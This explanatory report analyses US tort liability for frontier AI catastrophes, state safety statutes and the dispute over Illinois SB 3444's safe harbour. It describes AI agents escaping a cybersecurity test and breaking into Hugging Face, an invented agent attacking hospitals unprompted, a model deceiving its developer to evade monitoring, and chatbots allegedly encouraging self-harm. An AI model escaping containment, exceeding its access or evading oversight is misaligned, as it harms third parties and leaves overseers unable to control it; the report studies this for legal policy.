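# Who should pay when a frontier AI model contributes to a catastrophe: liability regimes and the dispute over safe harbours for published safety reports

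## What liability does and what counts as a critical harm

Liability for AI catastrophes falls under tort law, the part of civil law that determines when someone who has caused a loss must pay the person who suffered it. Frontier models are AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power (in many American bills, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations), and the company that trains one is its frontier developer. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote bills about the worst things these models might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attacking computer systems with no human in charge. Most of those bills put new duties on developers and leave injured people's existing claims unchanged, but Illinois Senate Bill 3444 of 2026 (SB 3444) would remove some of those claims when a developer has published certain safety documents.

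### Who sues whom, and for what

A tort case is a private lawsuit in which the person with the loss (the plaintiff) sues whoever they hold responsible (the defendant) for money, called damages. After a disaster involving a frontier model, the plaintiffs might be injured people, the families of the dead, businesses whose systems failed, or insurers trying to recover what they have paid out. The developer is the obvious defendant but rarely the only one, and each defendant has an interest in blaming the others. Another company may have built the product that ran on the model, a user may have given the model its instruction, and the owner of any computers it broke into may have neglected their security.

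*An Introduction to American Tort Law* explains that the plaintiff must prove the case by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal courts. Under almost every version of tort law, the plaintiff must show an injury and that the defendant caused it. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act or product (actual cause) and that the link between them is close enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible (proximate cause).

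With AI models the second part can be difficult, because a criminal who misuses a model stands between the developer and the victim. The New York State Legislature tried to deal with this in the original text of its *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act. That text attributed harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

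The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a briefing paper for Congress, lists compensation, deterrence and punishment as the aims of tort law. Punishment is mostly left to criminal law, and tort damages normally only make up for the plaintiff's losses, so the main aims in practice are compensation and deterrence. Compensation moves the loss from the victim to the party responsible. Deterrence works before anyone is hurt, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm its model does has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damages it would avoid.

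Compensation and deterrence usually go together, but a policy can achieve one without the other. For example, a public fund could compensate victims without making developers more careful, and a fine payable to the state could make developers careful but leave victims with nothing. Liability deters a company only to the extent that it expects to be sued, expects to lose, and has the money to pay, so a rule that looks severe may have little effect.

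### Liability after harm, regulation before it

Regulation imposes duties before harm occurs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, for example, lists duties and contains almost nothing about damages. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue together with its affiliates, must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovering them, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

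A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company that fails to publish its framework violates the rules even if no one is harmed. The rules don't give injured people a new claim for damages, but the act doesn't affect any claim they have under other law.

A regulator can step in before a disaster, without depending on a victim to find a lawyer and trace the cause. But legislators must decide in advance what to require of developers who understand the technology better than they do. Liability uses the developer's own knowledge by leaving the choice of precautions to the developer and letting a court examine the result afterwards. In a case about mass deaths, however, the court can act only after people have died.

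A legislature can use both safety duties and liability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have imposed safety duties before release, including a duty of reasonable care, and let the Attorney General sue for damages as well as penalties.

### From the hardest rule for a victim to the easiest

Liability rules differ mainly in what a plaintiff must prove about the defendant's behaviour. The five terms below describe most of these rules, in order from least to most favourable to the victim.

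A **safe harbour** protects a party from liability if that party meets stated conditions. A victim who could have won under the ordinary rules may lose because of it. How much protection it gives depends on its conditions and exceptions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) contains a safe harbour for developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protocol describes how the developer tests for and limits severe risks, and the report summarises the results for a particular model.

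**Recklessness.** A reckless defendant goes ahead despite a serious risk that it knows about or that is obvious, even though reducing the risk would be a small burden by comparison. A developer might be reckless if its own tests showed that a model would attack hospital networks and it released the model anyway to save a week's work. The plaintiff typically needs evidence of what people inside the company knew, which is hard to get. SB 3444 uses the word "recklessly" without defining it, so a court would have to define it.

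**Negligence** is failure to take reasonable care, judged by what a reasonable person would have done. A developer can be negligent without knowing of a danger if a careful developer would have looked for it and acted. Negligence has been the usual basis of American tort law since the 19th century, according to Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*; older English law paid little attention to fault and aimed mainly to make injurers pay.

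Under product liability, makers and sellers answer for harm from products that are defective in their manufacture, design or warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2019) lists what the plaintiff must generally prove: that the defendant sold the product, that it was a commercial seller of such products, that the product was defective when sold, that the plaintiff was injured, and that the defect actually and proximately caused the injury. The list does not include carelessness by the seller. In an AI case, the plaintiff could still have trouble establishing that a model is a "product" and that its behaviour was a "defect".

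Under **strict liability**, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, whether or not it took reasonable care. A tiger's owner, for example, is liable for injuries the tiger causes even if the cage was well built. Strict liability survived the rise of negligence in a few areas of law; Justia's examples are injuries from wild animals kept as pets and crops damaged by straying livestock.

Lawyers often classify product liability as a form of strict liability, as the Congressional Research Service does. It is listed separately here because the victim must still prove a defect. In cases about design or warnings, the argument over what counts as defective can come close to an argument over reasonable care, so the difference between neighbouring rules varies from case to case. The order also leaves out causation, which the victim must prove even under strict liability. Where it is hard to show that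 a model helped with a weapon, reducing what the victim must prove about the developer's conduct does little to help.

### How large a harm the laws have in mind

Critical harm is used here as a general term for harm above a statutory threshold. Each legislature words its test differently, and the details matter more than the headline figures. The table gives the tests in SB 3444 as introduced, SB 53 as enacted, and SB 1047 as it passed the legislature.

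| Law | People | Money | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in property | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it |
| SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50, from a single incident | More than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, from a single incident | Expert-level help with such a weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user |
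| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million of damage, except on the weapons route | Such a weapon; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crime-like conduct with limited human oversight; or other grave harms of comparable severity |

The lower threshold, more than 50 victims, has become the common one. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, and the legislature halved it before enactment. New York's original RAISE text required 100 or more victims or at least $1 billion in damages, and the amended law requires more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended law on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives January 1, 2027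 as its effective date. Even in Illinois, both houses passed a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), with California's figures and nearly the same wording.

SB 3444 and SB 53 count only property damage, so the medical bills and lost wages of injured people probably do not count towards their $1 billion threshold. SB 1047 covered "damage" without that limit and set the threshold at $500 million, adjusted annually for inflation from 2026. Its weapons clause had no money test, so a radiological device that made a city district unusable but hurt few people would have had to qualify under the clause on harms of comparable severity.

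SB 53 also has exclusions that SB 3444 lacks. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share value as property loss. Its single-incident rule also prevents many small events from being added together, which SB 3444's definition does not rule out.

The definitions differ mainly in their legal effect. In SB 53, the definition describes a risk that developers must assess and manage, so widening it adds to their duties. In SB 3444, it describes harm for which a developer may escape liability, so a wider definition gives developers more protection. Even similar wording can have different effects. The original RAISE text's definition of critical harm was close to SB 3444's, but New York's legislators used it to forbid the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

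Small differences in drafting can change which harms a developer must pay for. The original RAISE text and SB 1047 covered unsupervised conduct by a model that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 3444 uses ordinary negligence instead of gross negligence, so it covers more crimes and therefore more harms that a developer need not pay for. SB 3444 also treats a model as a frontier model if the model used more than 10^26 operations *or* cost more than $100 million in computing, while the original RAISE text required both for a model trained in the ordinary way.

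The threshold has an odd effect in a safe harbour, because it protects the developer only once the harm is gravest. Suppose a model seriously injures 99 people by one of the listed routes and does little damage to property. The ordinary law applies, and the victims can sue for negligence. If the model seriously injures one more person, a developer that has met SB 3444's conditions has a defence against all 100. A supporter could answer that developers most need certainty about the largest claims, because those threaten a company's existence.

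### An invented case: the hospital attack

The following facts are invented, and serve only to show how the different rules would treat the same event.

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks in several steps. In a hypothetical case, an agent running on a frontier model receives an ordinary task and, while doing it, breaks into hospital systems without being asked to. As a result, 140 people are seriously injured. The total harm is $5 billion, including $3 billion in property damage.

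The developer could have spent $20 million a year on a precaution that would have cut the yearly chance of this event from 1% to 0.4%.

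## What US law says now

As of early December 2026, no federal or state statute appeared to assign liability for catastrophes caused by frontier models. State attorneys general are relying on older laws to act against developers. On October 14, eight of them each sued OpenAI in their own state courts without waiting for federal rules on AI (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

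Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort liability applies unless a statute removes it, and that no statute removes it for software. The most detailed study of what this means for large disasters is *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report for the research institute RAND by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. It concludes that developers already owe a general duty of care, but that it is uncertain how courts will apply that duty to AI.

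Legislation is lacking, and no American court appears to have decided a case in which a frontier model contributed to mass casualties. Judges often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of tort law, but the Institute began a project on AI liability only in October 2024.

### The hospital victims' suit, step by step

Suppose the 140 injured people in the invented hospital case sue the developer for negligence.

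Where the harm is physical, the developer usually can't escape a duty of care to these patients by arguing that they have no contract with it and may never have used its model. An analysis in Lawfare explains that a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that this duty does not come from contract. A user who accepts the terms of service can't waive the claims of a patient who never agreed to them.

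The number of victims could still lead a court to deny liability. After New York City's 1977 blackout, a tenant who fell in a dark common area of his building sued the electricity company. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the company owed him no duty, because he had no contract with it for those areas and the judges wanted to keep its liability within manageable limits. In 2001 the same court refused to hold handgun manufacturers liable in negligence to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The hospital victims could reply that the electricity company failed to supply a service and the guns passed through the hands of criminals, whereas here the developer's own system caused the harm. This is a good reply, but no court has ruled on it.

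Next the victims must prove breach, meaning that the developer was careless. Many judges apply the test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The $20 million precaution in the hospital case would have reduced the expected loss by $30 million a year (0.6% of $5 billion), so the developer should have paid for it.

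Real plaintiffs won't have such clear numbers. They will need the developer's internal test results and expert witnesses to explain them, and both sides will argue about what other developers do. According to RAND, developers that skip the industry's leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. A developer that follows common industry practice is in a better position but can still be found negligent, since courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

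Nobody may be able to say which precaution would have stopped the agent. Product liability law handles similar cases with its "malfunction doctrine", which lets a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that normally happens only if it is defective. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should bring a similar doctrine into negligence law. Negligence law already lets a jury infer carelessness from some accidents, but only the kinds that rarely happen without it. A developer could reply that the inference doesn't apply because models misbehave even when developers are careful.

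To prove factual causation, the victims must show that the agent caused their injuries and that reasonable care would have prevented them. Computer records may settle whether the agent caused the injuries. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A model's contribution to a weapon is harder to trace, because the builder may have combined the model's advice with textbooks and prior training.

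The second part, causation, is a close call even with the invented numbers. The precaution would have prevented six in ten such attacks, so there is a 60% chance it would have prevented this one, just enough to meet the more-likely-than-not standard. Suppose instead that it would have cut the yearly chance only to 0.55%. It would still have been worth $22.5 million a year, and skipping it would still have been careless. But it would have stopped fewer than half of such attacks, so the victims would probably lose. Courts also hesitate to decide causation on a percentage alone, and would look for evidence about this particular attack.

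### When a user or an agent stands in between

Even a careless developer can avoid liability if someone else's independent act broke the causal chain between its conduct and the harm. In the hospital case, the user only gave the agent an ordinary task, so the developer would have to blame the agent itself. California has barred that argument since January 1, 2026. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that other people share the blame.

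Elsewhere, a court would probably ask whether a developer could have foreseen this kind of break-in. After July 2026, it would be hard for a developer to argue that it could not have. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", according to IBTimes UK, and a plaintiff injured by a later intrusion could quote that against any developer.

A developer has a better defence when someone deliberately misuses its model. Courts often treat an intentional crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. RAND found considerable uncertainty about how judges would treat misuse of a model, and expected that states might differ markedly. A developer's own publications could weaken this defence. If its safety protocol lists help with biological weapons among the risks it tests for, it can hardly claim that such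 misuse was unforeseeable.

If the hospitals or the company that built the agent share the blame, the developer may pay less. In some states a victim can collect the full award from any one responsible defendant. In others each defendant pays only its own share, so a victim who wins against all of them may still go partly unpaid if one is insolvent.

### Financial losses and the choice of state law

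An injured patient can recover medical bills and lost wages, and a hospital can recover the cost of damaged equipment. A supplier that lost a month's sales because the hospital was closed usually gets nothing, because negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers because of a nearby gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. Courts disagree on whether corrupted data counts as damaged property, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks.

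The rule also weakens deterrence. Suppose $1.5 billion of the $5 billion hospital loss falls on businesses in the supplier's position. The developer then faces claims for at most $3.5 billion, and the $20 million precaution saves it only $21 million a year in expected damages. If slightly more of the loss were excluded, the precaution would cost more than it saved. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model's behaviour is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. That would probably help the supplier, since breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime when a person does it.

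All of these rules vary by state, and one attack could hit hospitals in several. Most states apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which in injury cases is usually the one where the injury happened. California compares each state's interest in having its own law applied, and a few states use the law of the place of injury. Patients hurt by the same agent could therefore have different rights. A safe harbour enacted in Illinois would protect a developer only where the court applied Illinois law, so it might not protect it from a claim by a patient injured in Indiana.

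### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two defences have protected technology companies from many earlier lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a social media post can therefore generally sue the author but not the platform.

Section 230 protects online services from liability for content provided by others, but it fits a model's answers badly because the developer's system composes them. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content counts as a provider of it. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but remarks at oral argument are not binding. A developer has a stronger claim to protection when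 its model merely repeats a web page it has retrieved.

In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware's Superior Court let the commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations that he says its AI made about him. His claim treats the AI's output as Google's own statement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable, a lower standard than the federal one. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of who will win.

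For the hospital victims, Section 230 hardly matters. They complain that an agent broke into computers, and publishing has nothing to do with it.

The First Amendment defence assumes that a model's output is speech. Courts have used the amendment to protect authors and publishers from liability for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, a concession an AI developer is unlikely to make.

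The defence is therefore strongest when a model explains something and a person then commits the crime, and much weaker when an AI agent acts by itself. A command that opens a hospital's database is text, but courts don't usually protect a crime just because it was committed using words.

### What the chatbot suits have decided

The most cited ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the mother's claims proceed. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal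 the ruling before trial. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a jury verdict or an appellate precedent.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Their *First Amended Complaint* includes strict product liability and negligence claims, each for both defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues Raine misused the product, broke its terms of service, and had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT.

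A California court has since brought *Raine* together with similar suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Raines and another plaintiff opposed this. The order covers how the courts will manage the cases and does not address who is liable.

The other plaintiff that objected was First County Bank, executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. The claim is closer to the hospital case than *Raine* is, because Adams was not the user. Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court, and on April 13, 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss that suit as a duplicate. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that encouraging someone to harm another person raises a different question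 from encouraging self-harm. He did not decide whether OpenAI had done either.

The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University come closest to the problem of deliberate misuse. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the court accepts the first argument, victims of a chemical or biological attack would face the same objection whenever the attacker got only facts from a model. If the court rejects it, they would have a precedent involving third parties harmed by a chatbot user's crime, though other states' courts could decline to follow it.

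States have also brought claims. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the grounds include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and consumer protection law, and that the state wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation, according to Rinkerman (2026).

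These cases will not settle how the law treats mass harm. They mostly concern a chatbot's messages to one troubled person over weeks or months, and the parties mainly dispute the design of the conversation and that person's state of mind. No judge in these cases has had to decide whether a developer owes a duty to thousands of strangers, how to divide a loss of billions, or what happens when an AI agent carries out the harmful act itself.

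### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion raised the last of those questions in a real case. About 700 agents running on OpenAI models took part after escaping a cybersecurity test. They stole credentials and reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems, according to the lawsuit described in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The known damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and nobody reported a physical injury.

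Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed that lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's computer crime statute. LASST wants a court order restraining OpenAI's conduct. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

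LASST faces two obstacles. The agents did not hack LASST, so it must show a loss of its own. It points to the staff time it spent educating regulators and the public about the incident, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association in 2023. The harder obstacle may be the computer crime statute, which requires that the defendant *knowingly* accessed a system or caused someone to access it. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff acted with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". Section 1714.46 bars OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defence, but LASST would still have to prove what OpenAI's employees knew.

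California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on November 16. He also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's rights. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. The higher figure is not a count of successful attacks. No court had ruled on the claims as of November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

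Public nuisance would suit the state because the state could sue before a catastrophe happens, but the outcome is hard to predict. California courts used the claim to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in a 2021 case against an opioid manufacturer.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted misleading statements to consumers. The orders Bonta wants would matter more than the penalties, since they could change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits.

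OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This response could help either side in a later negligence case, because it suggests that careful developers have the problem too but also shows that all of them knew about it.

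Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either case, and neither case is about compensating injured people. At most, these suits could establish that a developer is legally responsible for what its agents do during a test, so the hospital victims would not have to argue that point.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Three state measures deal directly with catastrophic risk: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act and SB 315 impose publication and reporting duties similar to those already described for SB 53, but the three measures differ in their deadlines and penalties. The table uses the amended text of the RAISE Act and the version of SB 315 that both houses passed.

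| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | In stages, with the protocol and audits due from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
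| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest in checking what developers write about themselves. Each year a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer would also have to send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. It could meet the Illinois rules by following a federal standard that the state had designated as equivalent.

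However, its reporting rule could leave a state unaware of a near miss. The Illinois General Assembly's text counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would have to qualify some other way, for example because the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring and so showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, so victims would probably have to get them through a lawsuit.

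The penalties are small compared with the losses the legislators had in mind. A $1 million fine is 0.02% of the hospital loss, and it goes to the state.

None of the three measures gives victims a private right of action. People sometimes mistake this for immunity, which would defeat even a well-supported negligence claim. The 140 patients cannot sue *under* SB 315 over the developer's skipped audit, but they can still sue for negligence, and SB 315 expressly leaves their rights and remedies under existing law unchanged.

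The statutes may help victims indirectly. In many states, violating a safety statute counts as evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered. California then presumes negligence unless the defendant justifies or excuses the violation. New York can treat the violation as negligence in itself, while Illinois treats it as strong but rebuttable evidence. Patients injured in a cyberattack seem to be among the people these laws were written to protect.

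Victims would still have to show that the violation caused their injuries. An incident report filed late, after the attack, could not have caused it, but failing to run a test promised in the developer's protocol might have. Both SB 53 and SB 315 penalise large developers that don't follow their own protocols, which gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague protocol is hard to break. A judge might also decide that legislators who withheld a private right of action did not want victims to rely on the statute in another type of claim. No court appears to have ruled on this point for any of these laws.

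Under ordinary tort law, a developer that complied with the safety statutes could cite that as evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a reasonable developer would have done more. SB 3444 would take that question away from the jury in critical harm cases if the developer had met the bill's conditions.

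## The case for immunity in return for published safety reports

Under SB 3444, a frontier developer that published its safety work and followed its own plan before releasing a model would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Ordinary tort law does not offer this trade. It makes sense if the public gains more from the disclosure, and from developers knowing their liability in advance, than victims lose without their negligence claims.

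### What the developer gives and gets

Under section 10(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer is not liable for a critical harm it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it meets two conditions. It must have published a safety protocol on its website and adhered to it before releasing the model, and it must have published a transparency report at the time of release. The wording appears to cover every kind of claim, so a victim could not avoid it by suing under product liability instead of negligence.

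The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms, what results would lead it to treat a model as a critical risk, and what it might then do. It must describe the developer's safeguards, how the developer checks that they work, and whether outsiders help with the assessment. It must also cover cybersecurity, including how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it). A developer that runs the model itself must explain in the protocol how it will watch for critical harm and respond. Finally, the protocol must describe how the developer decides when a model's new risks call for further assessment.

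The transparency report can be much shorter. It names the model, summarises the assessment results, and describes what the developer did about any risks it found. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. The bill also allows some shortcuts, such as when a model is much like one the developer has already evaluated.

SB 3444 does not require a developer to publish either document. A large developer that fails to publish its framework risks a civil penalty under California's SB 53, but under SB 3444 it would lose only the defence and remain subject to ordinary tort law.

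### The hospital case under SB 3444

The attack on the hospitals easily counts as a critical harm, with 140 people seriously injured and $3 billion in property damage. It also happened in one of the listed ways, because the agent acted on its own and breaking into hospital computers would be a crime if a person did it. The patients could argue that the user's instruction was "meaningful human intervention", but the user asked only for an ordinary task.

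Next, the court would have to decide whether the developer was reckless. Skipping the precaution was careless, but recklessness usually requires that the precaution be cheap compared with the risk. This one would have cost $20 million a year, two-thirds of what it would have saved. A jury would probably find the developer negligent but not reckless. It could find recklessness if the precaution had cost $500,000, or if the developer's own tests had shown agents attacking hospital systems.

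Suppose the developer promised in its protocol to test agents for unauthorised break-ins, ran the tests, and posted a summary of the results on release day. It then has a defence, so the patients recover nothing from the developer even if they can prove negligence.

If the developer skipped one of the promised tests, it would lose the defence, and the patients wouldn't have to show that the missing test would have made any difference. A court might overlook a trivial lapse. Even without the defence, the patients would still have to prove carelessness and causation under ordinary law. The adherence condition also seems to stop at release, so a developer that later abandoned the monitoring it had promised would apparently keep its defence unless the lapse was reckless.

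SB 3444 doesn't settle who must prove that the developer met the conditions. Courts usually put that burden on the party relying on a defence, which here is the developer.

The bill would protect only companies that have trained a frontier model or started to train one. The patients could still sue a hospital that neglected its security, or the company that built the agent if it only used someone else's model. Those defendants might not be able to pay billions.

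### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the bill on February 4, 2026. According to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill went to the Senate's executive committee and then to a panel on AI and social media. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times. On May 22, when the last extension ran out, the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. The history records no votes, and in July BillTrack50 (2026) still listed the May 22 referral as the last action. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

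OpenAI's support for the bill became widely known through WIRED's reporting, which PPC Land dates to April 9. According to Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the bill's approach reduces "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also told Fortune that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

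WIRED reported the following week that Anthropic, a rival developer, was lobbying against the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told Fortune that transparency legislation should make developers accountable and not give them "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261, whose contents later became SB 315.

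OpenAI changed course in mid-May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints the passage from the news site Transformer. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and opened a path towards harmonisation with emerging national standards. She wrote that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbour, and that "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework". OpenAI, like Anthropic, now supported SB 315.

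Niedermeyer's account fits the part of the April statement that Fortune printed, which does not mention liability, but it is harder to reconcile with how Cunningham's bill works. The publication requirements exist only as conditions of the safe harbour, so without that clause SB 3444 would give developers no reason to publish anything. A company could sincerely like the bill's links to national standards and dislike its immunity, but Cunningham would have had to rewrite the bill to separate the two.

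### Why a legislature might accept the trade

Cunningham's bill contains no findings or statement of purpose. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) provides much of a fuller defence of this kind of bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote before SB 3444 existed and was defending a different plan, but most of his complaints about tort law would support any safe harbour.

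**Predictable exposure.** Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce few precedents, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Ball fears that judges and juries with no expertise will set the first serious safety standards for frontier AI, based on the facts of whichever cases come first. He recalls the insurance crisis of the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, as well as day-care providers and municipalities, could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. He argues that American developers are racing against China and that one bad ruling could set them back by far more than a month.

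In the hospital case, a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion loss averages $50 million a year, which a large developer can budget for. But the developer would pay nothing in most years and might one day owe the full $5 billion, and an insurer that can't estimate the chance of that may refuse coverage.

Ball's account of the history also somewhat weakens his case, because the later reforms he credits with making tort law more predictable, such as caps on some kinds of damages, left injured people able to sue. SB 3444 would still leave some uncertainty. A developer could know in advance that it had published the right documents, but whether it had followed them and whether it had been reckless are questions of fact, which a court often can't answer until both sides have exchanged evidence.

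Ball also thinks lawsuits are an inefficient way to compensate victims. He cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, an administrative alternative to suing. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but SB 3444 would not create one.

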